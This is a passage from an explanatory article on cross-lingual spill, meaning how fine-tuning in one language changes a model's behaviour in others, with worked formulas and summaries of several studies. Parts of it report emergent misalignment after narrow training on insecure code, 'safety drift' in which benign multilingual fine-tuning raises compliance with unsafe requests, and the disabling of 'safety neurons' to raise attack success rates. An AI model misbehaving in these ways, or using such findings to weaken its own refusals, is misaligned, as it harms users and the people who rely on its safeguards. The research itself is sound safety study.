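# Cross-lingual spill in fine-tuning, and why one random seed cannot establish it

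## What cross-lingual spill is and how it is measured

Cross-lingual spill is the change in a language model's behaviour in one language caused by fine-tuning it on data in another. For example, a company might fine-tune a chatbot on English customer-service transcripts and then find that it refuses fewer dangerous requests in Hindi, although the training data contained no Hindi. Spill can also be welcome, as when fine-tuning on English science questions raises the model's science score in Hindi. Researchers also use the terms transfer, spillover, interference and drift, sometimes for quite different quantities.

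A language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the program on a very large body of text. A multilingual model is trained on text in many languages and uses the same weights for all of them. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a small dataset that the developer picks for some purpose, such as teaching the model a task or a tone of voice. Because the languages share weights, fine-tuning a model on English prompts can also change its answers to Hindi ones.

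Many experiments fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The model uses W + (α/r)·BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices, r (the rank) is the inner dimension they share, and α is a scaling constant. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, but LoRA with rank 32 trains only about 262,000. This saving matters because a spill experiment needs a separate training run for every source language and every repetition.

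LoRA is a reasonable substitute for full fine-tuning on average, but it is less reliable in individual cases. Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues compared the two methods on part of their material in *Donors and Recipients* (2025). The mean effects differed by 0.04 percentage points and the individual effects correlated at about 0.83, but the two methods agreed on the direction of an effect in only about 67% of cases.

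Training also involves chance. The program shuffles the examples, and LoRA's new matrices start with random values. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices, and a run is one complete fine-tuning with one seed. Runs with different seeds produce different models even when the data and settings are identical. The standard deviation of a result across such runs is its seed spread.

### The spill of a directed pair

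Call the language of the fine-tuning data the source language, s. A target language, t, is one in which researchers test the model but did not fine-tune it. A source and a target in order make a directed pair, so English to Hindi and Hindi to English are two pairs. Let B(t) be a number that describes the model's behaviour on a fixed set of prompts in t, such as a refusal rate or a test score. The spill from s to t is then

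S(s→t) = average over seeds of [ B(t) after training on s − B(t) before training ]

A positive S means that B went up, whether or not a rise is good.

Because S is averaged over seeds, it describes a training procedure, and a claim about it is a recipe claim. The bracketed term for a single run supports only a checkpoint claim, which is about one trained model. A company about to release that model needs the checkpoint claim. A researcher who writes that "English fine-tuning weakens Hindi refusals" is making a recipe claim, which is also a sign-level claim because it gives a direction but no size.

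A spill matrix lists the values of S, with a row for each source language and a column for each target language. In an invented example, a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests in English and 70% in Hindi before training. Averaged over runs, fine-tuning on English data lowers these rates to 76% and 60%, and fine-tuning on Hindi data lowers the English rate to 79%.

| Invented example: change in refusal rate, in percentage points | Tested in English | Tested in Hindi |
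|---|---|---|
| Trained on English | (−4) | −10 |
| Trained on Hindi | −1 | – |

The spill from English to Hindi is 60 − 70 = −10 points, and from Hindi to English it is 79 − 80 = −1 point. This difference between the two directions is called asymmetry. The diagonal cells are for the training language itself and hold no spill, so one is in brackets and the other is empty. In this example, the side effect in Hindi is larger than the direct effect in English, so a developer who tested only in English would see a small part of what the training did.

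Percentage points are the simplest unit, but they treat a fall from 98% to 88% like a fall from 70% to 60%. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) study spillover between traits instead of languages. They push a model towards one trait, such as power-seeking, and measure the change in 23 others. They also subtract the score before from the score after, but first convert each score to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, the fall from 98% to 88% is more than four times as large as the fall from 70% to 60%.

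Whether scores are averaged in points or in log-odds can even change the sign of the result. Suppose one prompt's score rises from 50 to 60 while another's falls from 98 to 90. The average in points goes up by 1, but the average in log-odds goes down. Any claim about the sign therefore has to specify the scale. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so each cell of their matrices describes one trained model, not an average over seeds.

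Dymkiewicz and colleagues built this kind of matrix. They took nine models from three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) and fine-tuned each with LoRA on one test in one language at a time, using at most 300 examples. Then they retested the model in all eleven languages and averaged the change over three seeds. On the same test in other languages, training in English raised Hindi scores by 0.95 points, and training in Hindi raised English scores by 0.90. The change was positive for all 110 directed language pairs.

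That uniform picture depends on averaging, since each cell pools four tests and nine models. Scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 3.91 points on average, while those on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, fell by 0.03. TruthfulQA alone accounts for nearly four fifths of the overall mean gain of 1.25 points. In 7.1% of individual cases, the score fell by a point or more. A positive cell is therefore weak evidence of how any one model did on any one test.

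### Control runs

The formula for S compares a model before and after training, so it captures all the effects of training together. A model trained on multiple-choice questions in English may learn facts or only the layout of the questions, and either could raise its Hindi score. To find out how much of a change comes from the content of the data, researchers need a control fine-tuning run that uses the same language, length and settings but leaves out the content under study.

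Suppose, in the invented example, that the English data consisted of dangerous requests with compliant answers. A control run uses the same requests with harmless answers, and it lowers the Hindi refusal rate by 6 points, from 70% to 64%. Then

effect of the content = S(with content) − S(control) = (−10) − (−6) = −4 points

Only 4 of the 10 points are due to the content. The other 6 would have come from this sort of English fine-tuning anyway. The starting rate of 70% cancels out, which leaves the difference between the two trained models, 60 − 64. The choice of control determines what counts as "content". If the control had used English cooking recipes, it would have lacked the dangerous requests as well as the compliant answers, and the difference might have been larger or smaller than 4 points.

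*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses closely matched controls to study emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for instance on insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts with well-behaved answers, using the same settings and seed. The controls showed almost none of the misbehaviour, so nearly all of it comes from the answers in the training data rather than from fine-tuning itself. Sharing a seed removes differences in data order and starting values within each comparison. However, they trained each model only once per dataset, so it is unknown whether another seed would have given the same difference.

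Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change how safely a model behaves. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models after fine-tuning on such data in nine languages. Compliance with unsafe requests rose fourfold in some combinations of training and test language. The paper's term for this is "safety drift".

Hunter and colleagues use "drift" in a narrower sense, for the part of a change that stays the same whichever trait they trained. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved the model towards its base version, from before it was trained as an assistant. If refusals fade along with the rest of that assistant training, almost any fine-tuning could lower them, and the drop would also appear in a control run. Controls changed almost nothing in one study, while harmless data changed a great deal in another, so researchers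 need to measure the size of the control effect for each new language pair.

In *Isolating the Language Shell*, Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) held the content fixed and varied the language, whereas a control run does the reverse. They paired school mathematics questions in Korean, Chinese or German with three versions of the same correct solution: the English original, a translation into the question's language, and a mixture that kept the English reasoning but put key terms in that language. They fine-tuned separate copies of two small models on each version, with two seeds.

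One of the models, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 35.2% on the medium-difficulty Korean problems after training on the English version, 25.6% after the translation and 40.8% after the mixture. The test had only 125 problems, and in many other settings the results for the three versions were hard to tell apart. Still, a 15-point gap from wording alone is a warning for anyone comparing spill from English to Hindi with spill from Hindi to English. Unless the two training sets contain the same examples in translation, part of any difference may come from their content. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did use the same examples in all eleven languages.

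Kwon and colleagues also recorded which language the models wrote in. On the easier Korean problems, the Qwen model trained on English solutions wrote less than 1% of its reasoning in Korean, while the one trained on translations wrote nearly 99% in Korean. So "behaviour in Korean" can mean English reasoning in reply to a Korean question. B(t), as defined above, refers to the language of the prompt, so a spill experiment on free-form answers should report the language of the reply separately.

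### Dividing by the target's own gain

A spill of 2 points is hard to judge without knowing how far the target score can move. A normalised measure therefore divides the change that another language's data produces by the change that the target language's own data produces. Buitrago, Pareras and colleagues (2026) define such a ratio for speech models in *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks* and call the table of its values the cross-lingual transfer matrix. Their two tasks are recognising a speaker's gender and speaker verification, which means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person.

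The calculation starts from a model that has trained on N samples in the target language, i, and adds N further samples, either from i itself or from a donor language, j:

self-gain of i = score on i after N + N samples from i − score on i after N samples from i

cross-gain of i from j = score on i after N samples from i and N from j − score on i after N samples from i

matrix entry = cross-gain / self-gain

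An entry below 0 means that the donor's data hurt performance in the target language. An entry between 0 and 1 means that it helped, but less than the same amount of the target's own data would have, and an entry above 1 means that it helped more. In speaker verification, adding Russian and Belarusian data to each other's training gave entries of 1.35 and 1.46.

The transfer matrix has targets as rows and donors as columns, the reverse of the spill matrix. The model has also already trained on the target language, whereas in a spill experiment it has trained only on the source.

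The ratio becomes unstable when the divisor is small. If X is the cross-gain, Y the self-gain and R = X/Y, and the errors in X and Y are independent, then the standard error of R is roughly

(1/|Y|) · √(σX² + R²·σY²)

where σX and σY are the standard errors of the two gains. (Here both gains subtract the same starting score, so their errors are correlated and the exact figure differs, but the factor 1/|Y| remains.) Take an error of 0.01 in the cross-gain alone. With a self-gain of 0.304 it shifts the ratio by 0.03. With a self-gain of 0.037 it shifts the ratio by 0.27.

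These two divisors are the average self-gains that Buitrago and colleagues measured for gender recognition and speaker verification, on scores that run from 0 to 1. Over ten seeds, the median standard error of a matrix entry was 0.062 for gender recognition and 0.468 for speaker verification. Speaker verification therefore has a divisor about eight times smaller and a median standard error seven and a half times larger.

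Buitrago and colleagues still judge the matrix reliable, because the entries in speaker verification are also large, with a root mean square of 2.25. That holds for the large entries, but for German and Portuguese they report −2.02 in one direction and −0.32 in the other. The second value is less than one typical standard error from zero, so ten seeds are not enough to determine its sign.

The ratio is meaningless when the self-gain is zero or negative, and Buitrago and colleagues define it only for positive self-gains. They use learning curves to choose an N at which extra data still makes a visible difference, which is 60 pairs of samples for gender recognition and 1,000 single samples for speaker verification. For refusals, the self-gain is often not positive. If training on Hindi data lowered Hindi refusals by 20 points in the invented example, dividing −10 by −20 would give +0.5, which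 looks like a benefit although refusals fell in both cases. Dividing by a positive self-gain doesn't change the sign of the spill, so the undivided difference is safer for claims about sign.

*Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages* (Buitrago and Hernando, 2026), a follow-up on five languages of the Iberian peninsula, averaged 100 runs per configuration, from 20 samplings of the data and five seeds. It also found that some of the apparent effect of language came from differences between speakers, because standard tests use different speakers for each language. More runs would not remove this error. When Buitrago and Hernando tested the same bilingual speakers in both languages, the distance between the Spanish–Galician matrix and the pattern of a task in which language makes no difference fell from 0.51 to 0.31. For Spanish and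 Basque, the distance rose slightly.

In *Interference Matrix*, Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) normalised by a loss rather than a gain. They trained small text models from scratch, first on single languages and then on every pair from a set of 83, and divided the change in a language's loss (its prediction error) by its loss when trained alone. This ratio is steadier because the divisor stays well away from zero, but it gives only the proportional change in error, with no comparison to the effect of more data in the same language. All entries but one were negative, meaning that the second language did harm; Bosnian gained a little from Croatian. Alastruey and colleagues call this effect interference. It is related to spill but isn't an instance of it, because the models were not fine-tuned.

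### Neighbouring effects

A model can behave differently in two languages even if no experiment has changed it. Anthropic researchers sampled 309,815 conversations with three Claude models, spread evenly over 20 languages, for *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. They recorded which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each reply expressed, and condensed these into four scales. After they controlled for task, topic and the user's values, Claude leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and furthest towards rigour in English and Russian.

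The differences are modest. The Decoder points out that the four scales cover only about 15% of the variation left after those adjustments, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, assigned the labels. Anthropic does not know which properties of its training data cause the differences. Spill from English-heavy training may be one cause, but comparing languages within a finished model cannot show it, because there is no measurement from before that training.

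The invented example also contains a difference of this kind. Before any fine-tuning, the model's refusal rate was 10 points higher in English than in Hindi. The spill from English to Hindi is also 10 points, but only by coincidence. After English training, the gap is 16 points. This 6-point increase is not the spill either, because the English rate changed as well.

Word meanings can also leak from one language into another while a model writes. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) describe a model that used the French word "cravate", which means a necktie, for the ties that bind trees together, as if it covered every sense of the English "tie". They asked 16 models for five meanings of each of 100 such words in nine languages and checked the answers against dictionaries. The share of invalid meanings ranged from 20% for the best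 model to 41% for the worst. English dictionaries support about 70% of the rejected meanings, so the rest probably have other causes, such as invention.

Despite the similar name, concept-spilling is a property of a model at one moment. It would involve cross-lingual spill if fine-tuning the model on English data changed its rate of invalid French meanings.

Forgetting is harder to separate from spill, because the formula includes it too. A model that trains on something new can lose older skills, and if the loss affects Hindi, it appears in the Hindi column like any other change. Forgetting can be recognized because it also lowers skill on other tasks in the source language. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that scores fell by a point or more in 7.1% of cases on the same test in another language, and in 11.4% of cases on a different test in the same language. For example, training on TruthfulQA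 lowered scores on the science questions of ARC-Challenge by an average of 0.43 points within the same language.

A drop in Hindi scores after English training is therefore a reason to check other English tasks. If scores on those tasks fell by as much, the model has probably lost a general skill, and the loss has little to do with the change of language. If they held steady, general forgetting is a less likely explanation.

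## Why training in one language changes answers in another

Fine-tuning on English data changes weights that the model also uses for Hindi, and no step in the procedure checks how this affects Hindi. The effect depends on how the model uses those weights in each language.

### The effect of one training step

Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the answers in the data. Let w be the list of all the weights, L_s(w) the loss on data in the source language and L_t(w) the loss on data in the target language. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent takes a small step against the source gradient, g_s:

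w_new = w − η·g_s

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. For a short step, the change in any loss is roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights, so

L_t(w_new) − L_t(w) ≈ g_t · (w_new − w) = −η (g_t · g_s)

The dot product g_t · g_s multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. To this approximation, English training lowers the Hindi loss if the dot product is positive, raises it if negative, and leaves it unchanged if zero.

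Suppose a model has only two weights and its English gradient is (3, 1). With η = 0.01, one English step lowers the English loss by 0.01 × (3² + 1²) = 0.10. The effect on Hindi depends on the Hindi gradient:

| Hindi gradient | Dot product with (3, 1) | Change in Hindi loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | −0.04 |
| (−1, 1) | −3 + 1 = −2 | +0.02 |
| (1, −3) | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 |

A step on Hindi data, with gradient (1, 1), would lower the Hindi loss by 0.02, half as much as the English step does. The English gradient is longer, so the English step moves the weights further. This is one way a donor language can help a target language more than the target's own data can.

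The same algebra applies to any behaviour B(t), such as a refusal rate, that changes smoothly with the weights. B(t) then changes by about −η times the dot product of its gradient with g_s. Each behaviour has its own gradient, so the same English run can raise Hindi science scores and lower the Hindi refusal rate.

Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients of the training loss and the test loss both change as the weights move. The total effect on the test loss is roughly the sum of their dot products over all steps, plus curvature terms that grow with the step size. Runs with different seeds follow different paths, so their sums can differ. The dot product is the same in both directions, so if each language's loss serves as both training objective and test, any difference between the two directions must come from what the one-step approximation leaves out.

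Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) found some direct evidence for the role of gradients. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, they trained small models from scratch on invented facts in two artificial languages. They measured the cosine similarity (the dot product divided by the product of the lengths) between gradients for the same fact in the two languages, relative to the similarity between gradients for different facts in one language. Across training runs, this score correlated at 0.94 with the models' accuracy on facts they had seen only in the other language. But accuracy also rose with the share of facts that appeared in both languages, so the correlation doesn't prove that similar gradients caused the transfer.

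*Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, by Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, proposes shared gradients as a general mechanism by which language models generalise. They studied how circuits, the working parts of a model, emerge during training, but did not study transfer between languages.

### Why small changes to the weights can still spill

An obvious precaution is to keep the weights close to where they started, for instance with a low learning rate or a penalty on movement. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that this need not work. They measure spillover as the mean squared change in a model's outputs on some evaluation population, which could be a set of Hindi prompts. Their theorem gives a minimum for this quantity under the following assumptions:

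- Gradient descent on squared error fits a small number of examples, far fewer than the model has weights.
- The errors to correct are small and the model's gradients vary smoothly, so the weights stay close to their start and the outputs respond almost linearly to them.
- The fine-tuning examples supply independent directions in which to move the weights, so the model can fit each of them.
- Every direction that these examples supply also affects the evaluation outputs. The overlap, γ, is the size of this effect in the direction where it is weakest.

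The bound is then

spillover ≥ c · (γ · ‖r‖ / σ)²

where ‖r‖ is the size of the errors that fine-tuning has to correct, σ is the largest change in the fine-tuning outputs per unit of weight movement, and c is a constant. (Awasthi and colleagues also allow the outputs to be rescaled, which is left out here.)

In a linear model, moving the weights by one unit changes the fine-tuning outputs by at most σ, so correcting errors of size ‖r‖ takes a movement of at least ‖r‖/σ. Gradient descent can only move the weights along directions determined by the fine-tuning examples, and each unit of movement in those directions changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ, in root mean square. The mean squared change in the evaluation outputs is therefore at least (γ‖r‖/σ)². Most of the proof shows that curvature in a non-linear model weakens this bound by at most a constant factor.

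The theorem already assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values. A penalty on movement shortens the step but may not change its direction. A step shorter than ‖r‖/σ leaves part of the error uncorrected, which reduces both the spill and the change that the developer wanted.

The theorem bounds the mean squared change in outputs, so it doesn't show whether they rise or fall. For example, a linear model with two weights has output w · x. Fine-tuning should raise the output by 1 on an English example with x = (3, 1), so gradient descent adds (0.3, 0.1) to the weights. If half of the Hindi prompts have x = (1, 1) and half have x = (−1, −1), the output rises by 0.4 on the first half and falls by 0.4 on the second. The mean squared change is 0.16, the theorem's minimum for a linear model, but the average change is zero. The theorem can therefore guarantee that individual Hindi answers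 change even when the spill S(English→Hindi), which is an average, is zero.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on linear regression and on small networks, including one with a single attention layer, and averaged each condition over 40 random trials. They trained each model on two synthetic populations, changed the labels of a few examples from one population, fine-tuned the model on those examples, and measured the effect on the other population. Spillover rose with the number of directions the two populations shared. In the attention model, penalizing distance from the original weights substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover stayed large where the overlap was large.

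In another test, spillover grew as the evaluation inputs got further from the fine-tuning inputs. If language models behave the same way, fine-tuning in one language can change answers in another even when their text looks nothing alike.

That is still a guess, because none of these experiments involved a language model, and language models normally train on a different loss. The bound also weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because γ reflects the weakest direction. A single direction with no effect on Hindi makes γ zero even if all the others affect Hindi strongly, so a bound of zero doesn't rule out spill.

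### What languages share inside a model

Whether the gradients of two languages overlap depends on how much of the model's internal processing the languages share. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) examined this in models they trained themselves. The main ones had 12 layers (successive stages of processing) and about 178 million weights. The training text was in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of it.

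For each model, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates part of the model's computation using only a few active features at a time. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often has a recognisable meaning, such as "sports". Features in one layer can contribute to the output of any later layer, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another.

Harrasse and colleagues then counted how often each feature was active in each language. If p_l is the share of a feature's activity that falls in language l, its multilingual score is

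H = −Σ p_l · log p_l, divided by log 5

A feature that is equally active in all five languages scores 1, one that is active in only one language scores 0, and one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43. The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. This means the models first used features specific to the prompt's language, then shared features, and then language-specific features again to produce words.

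The pattern held for every mixture. It also held for a model trained without any English, whose scores peaked in layers 5 and 6, so a common space does not need English at its centre. Four-layer models had similar scores in every layer, which suggests the pattern may only appear in deeper models.

In the late layers, a few features were active on 50–100% of all tokens (words or pieces of words) in one language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off these features for one language and added those for another, the model's preference shifted substantially towards the word in the second language. Getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustment.

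In one experiment, fine-tuning copies of a model on Arabic, Chinese or German changed features most in the late layers, where most language-specific features are. But German training also changed Arabic features, and Chinese training showed similar interactions with French and Arabic. These results show spill in the model's features, but they don't establish whether its Arabic answers got better or worse.

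Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals. They treated each row or column of an attention matrix as a neuron and measured how much the model's output changed when they switched it off. For every language, they took the 3% of neurons in each layer with the largest effect on 802 harmful requests and removed those also in the top 3% for 1,000 harmless ones. The rest are that language's safety neurons, and those also on the English list are its shared safety neurons. The shared ones make up less than 0.3% of the total.

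To check that these neurons matter, Zhang and colleagues switched them off and measured the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfils. As a control, they switched off randomly chosen neurons. The figures below are from AdvBench-x, one of their two tests.

| Attack success rate | Unchanged | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all safety neurons, all languages | 15.6% | 15.4% | 41.5% |
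| Llama3.1-8B, all safety neurons, all languages | 30.2% | 31.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, shared neurons only, languages other than English | 18.1% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, shared neurons only, languages other than English | 34.3% | 34.4% | 40.7% |

The random controls changed almost nothing, so the shared neurons do contribute to refusals outside English. Languages with more shared neurons also had lower attack success rates. Switching off the shared neurons raised the attack success rate by 6 to 9 points, while switching off the full sets raised it by 26 to 37 points. The two averages cover slightly different languages, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the refusal behaviour depends on neurons outside the shared set. Zhang and colleagues' own figures therefore do not support their claim that other languages rely strictly on the neurons they share with English.

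Zhang and colleagues' training experiments support the same conclusion. When they trained only Llama's English safety neurons on safety examples in several languages, the attack success rate fell from 30.2% to 0.2%. Training an equal number of random neurons on the same examples cut it to 5.2%, so a model can also learn to refuse in many languages through other neurons. Refusals also spread to Bengali when it was left out of the training set, with Llama's attack success rate in that language falling from 65.7% to 12.8% on one test.

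### When languages stay separate

A model can also store the same fact separately for each language, in which case learning it in one does little for the other. Blum and colleagues studied when this happens using two artificial languages that consisted of random tokens and shared only names, cities and years. The training texts gave the years and cities in which invented people were born and died. The share of these events that appeared in both languages ranged from 0% to 30%, and the rest appeared in only one.

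Most of the models, which had about 2 million weights, recalled facts almost perfectly in new wording within the same language. Their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%, so a test in the training language is a poor guide to transfer. When 30% of events appeared in both languages, the models' internal representations of a death in Bern became similar in both, and facts transferred perfectly. When only 8% did, the representation of a death in Bern was closer to that of a death in Stuttgart described in the same language than to that of the same death described in the other language. This separation by language appeared early in training.

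The degree of unification can differ between kinds of fact within a single model. Even when the languages had no events in common, models recalled birth years across them with up to 99% accuracy, death years with 55% and cities with about 9%. There were 20 possible birth years, 30 death years and 100 cities.

Blum and colleagues attribute these results to the training data. Languages tend to separate when the language of a sentence helps to predict the answer and is easy to extract from the text. With 100 cities and 1,000 people, each city has only about ten births, so some cities will by chance appear mostly in one language. The model can then use the language as a clue before it has learned who was born where. Language is also a clue in real text, because Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than English texts do.

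To vary informativeness, they added the same new events to the training data in two ways. One version evened out how often each answer appeared in each language, and the other made the imbalance worse. Transfer was consistently poorest in the version with the greater imbalance.

To vary extractability, they had models read the text character by character instead of word by word, so that individual tokens no longer identified the language. This improved transfer, which was best when both languages were in lower case. Putting one language in capitals, without changing the content, made transfer worse. Using more sentence templates also helped, but ten times as many events or ten times as much training did not.

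The effect is much weaker in a real model. Blum and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on facts that appear in Wikipedia in only one of twelve languages. They used the similarity of the model's internal representations to predict whether it would answer correctly in another language. These predictions scored about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These models were trained from scratch, but fine-tuning starts from whatever arrangement earlier training left. The same English dataset could therefore plausibly spill into one target language and hardly at all into another. Within one directed language pair, some kinds of fact might carry over while others don't.

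### Why shared features do not mean equal spill

Even if all languages use the same features in the middle layers, fine-tuning in one language can affect the others unequally. Equal effects would follow only if every language used the shared features in the same way and training changed nothing else. In the two-weight example, English and Hindi both depend on both weights, but their gradients are (3, 1) and (−1, 1), so English training harms Hindi.

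A simple model makes the premise explicit. Suppose that a refusal rate depends on a shared feature h, which represents how dangerous a request seems, and on a part d_t that is specific to the language:

B(t) = c_t · h + d_t

The number c_t is the strength with which language t responds to the shared feature. If training on s changes h by Δh and the specific part by Δd_t, then

S(s→t) = c_t · Δh + Δd_t

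Spill is generally equal across target languages only if c_t, the weight on the shared feature h, and Δd_t, the change in the language-specific part, are the same for every target. Suppose English training lowers h by 10 points, and c is 1 for Hindi and 0.4 for Arabic. If nothing else changes, refusals fall by 10 points in Hindi and 4 in Arabic. If training also raises the Arabic-specific part by 6 points, Arabic refusals rise by 2 points while Hindi refusals still fall by 10, even though both languages use the same feature.

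There is evidence that c_t varies. When Harrasse and colleagues asked their models for the opposite of "men", a group of features that represents men and women together led to the right answer. Even in the model trained on equal amounts of all five languages, this group responded more strongly to English prompts than to others. In the model trained on 90% English, the group was missing for Arabic prompts, and the correct answer returned when the researchers added it artificially. This may be partly because the models read Arabic words in small, often meaningless fragments, which weakens the signal that reaches the shared features.

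Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* that language models translate through a shared internal space. They predicted translation quality from how well a model handles each language on its own. For Llama-3.1-8B, scores on a knowledge test in the two languages explained 73.9% of the variance in translation quality across pairs drawn from 18 languages. Adding a term for the interaction between source and target raised this only to 74.1%, so the model apparently has little machinery specific to particular language pairs.

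Yet average quality varied 9.3 times as much between target languages as between source languages, and 3.9 times as much in a second model, Aya-23-8B. Understanding a language may be easier than writing it well, although the quality measure, which counts matching word sequences, could exaggerate the difference. These are abilities of finished models, not effects of fine-tuning, but they show that performance can differ greatly between languages that share a common space.

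In the most direct counterexample, Zhang and colleagues trained models on only the English safety examples. They measured attack success rates on AdvBench-x, averaged over English and six other languages. In Llama3.1-8B, the rate fell from 30.2% to 7.2%, so the training carried over well. In Gemma2-9B, training on the same data raised the rate from 7.8% to 42.9%. English alone cannot explain that rise, because even if the model had begun to fulfil every harmful English request, the rate in the other six languages would still have had to rise by about 24 points on average. In Qwen3-8B, the rate fell by 3.4 points on AdvBench-x and rose by 1.9 points on the other test, MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per setting and no spread across seeds, so Qwen's small changes could have come out differently with another seed.

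## Opinions and speaking styles that carry over between languages

Companies fine-tune a model's opinions and speaking style as well as its skills. Changes to opinions and style can also spill into other languages, but one may carry over better than the other.

### Political opinions trained in English

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) tested whether opinions trained in English also appear in German, French, Spanish and Italian. They had models agree or disagree, in all five languages, with 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties.

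Models often change their answer when the wording changes, so a single reply is poor evidence of an opinion. Weeber and colleagues wrote each statement in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite. They put every version into six question templates, each with the answer options in both orders, which gave 72 prompts per statement. They sampled 30 replies to each prompt, for a total of 516,240 replies per model and language. A model with a stable opinion should give the same answer to a paraphrase and the reverse answer to a negation. Only six of the 15 models passed enough of these checks: Phi-3.5, Aya 23, Llama 3.1, Mixtral, Command R and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

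A model's stance on a policy issue is the number of replies in favour minus the number against, divided by the total. It runs from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour). Before further training, the six models' replies leaned left and differed little between languages. One exception was environmental protection, which the replies favoured more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

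Weeber and colleagues then trained Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 to lean left or right. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives a model two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of one relative to the other. The training data was all in English and came from election manifestos in seven countries, including the United States, Ireland and South Africa. They put 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements into the agree-or-disagree templates, with both answer orders, to make 20,000 examples. In the left-wing version of the data, the preferred answer agrees with left-wing statements and disagrees with right-wing ones, and the right-wing version reverses this. Because the two versions share a language, length and format, each can serve as a control for the other.

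On most policy issues, stances moved in the trained direction in all five languages. Right-wing training shifted them more, since the models had started on the left. After training, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages on any issue. Llama showed small differences on the welfare state and financial policy after right-wing training, but only the welfare state differences were significant.

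The training prompts looked like the test prompts, so the models might have learned only which option to pick. To check this, Weeber and colleagues had the models write short opinionated texts on topics such as privatisation and renewable energy, and a larger model rated the stance of each text. The left-trained models wrote the most left-leaning texts and the right-trained models the least, so the training changed more than their answers to a questionnaire.

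One side effect did differ between languages. The share of replies that clearly agreed or disagreed fell by 3 points in English, from 99.4% to 96.3%, but by 11 points in Spanish and 12 in French. Weeber and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including more refusals and replies in the wrong language. Part of the drop may also come from comparing different sets of models, since the figures before training average all six models and those after training average the four trained versions of Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1.

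Weeber and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used. In the paper's checklist, they answered yes to a question on whether readers can tell averages from single runs, but the sections they cite there don't give the number of training runs. The 30 replies to each prompt all come from the same trained model, so they don't show how much results vary between seeds.

### Why "no significant difference" is weaker than "the same effect"

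A significance test calculates the probability of observing a difference at least as large as the one measured if there were no true difference. Researchers usually call a difference significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. A higher p-value can mean that the true difference is close to zero or that the measurement is too noisy to detect it.

Political stance scores in *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) illustrate the problem. Each language's score is an average over 62 statements. The English score is −1.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.07 to −0.04, and the Spanish score is −0.03, with an interval from −0.97 to 0.86. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 1.07 has an interval from about −0.3 to 2.4. It is not significant, yet the data would also fit a true gap of 2 points, nearly twice the size of the English score itself. (The interval would be narrower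 if the same statements tend to score high or low in both languages.)

The Kruskal–Wallis test, which Weeber and colleagues used, can miss even a consistent difference between languages. It ranks the stances on all statements and compares the ranks between languages, without matching stances on the same statement. Suppose a model's English stances on 30 statements are spread evenly from −0.9 to 0.9, and its German stance on each statement is 0.1 higher. The p-value is then about 0.5, because the gap is small compared with the spread between statements. But all 30 stances differ in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 500 million cases.

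The test also compares the stances after training, not how far each language moved. If Spanish starts 0.2 to the left of English and both end at the same point, the test shows no difference, even though Spanish moved 0.2 further. This matters less here because the languages started close together.

To show that two effects are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence test. They first set a margin, the largest difference that they are willing to ignore, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. By convention, this is a 90% interval. Let D be the spill from English to Spanish minus the spill from English to German, and let the margin be 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1:

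| Invented 90% interval for D | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.04 to 0.05 | No | Yes |
| −0.20 to 0.30 | No | No |
| 0.02 to 0.07 | Yes | Yes |

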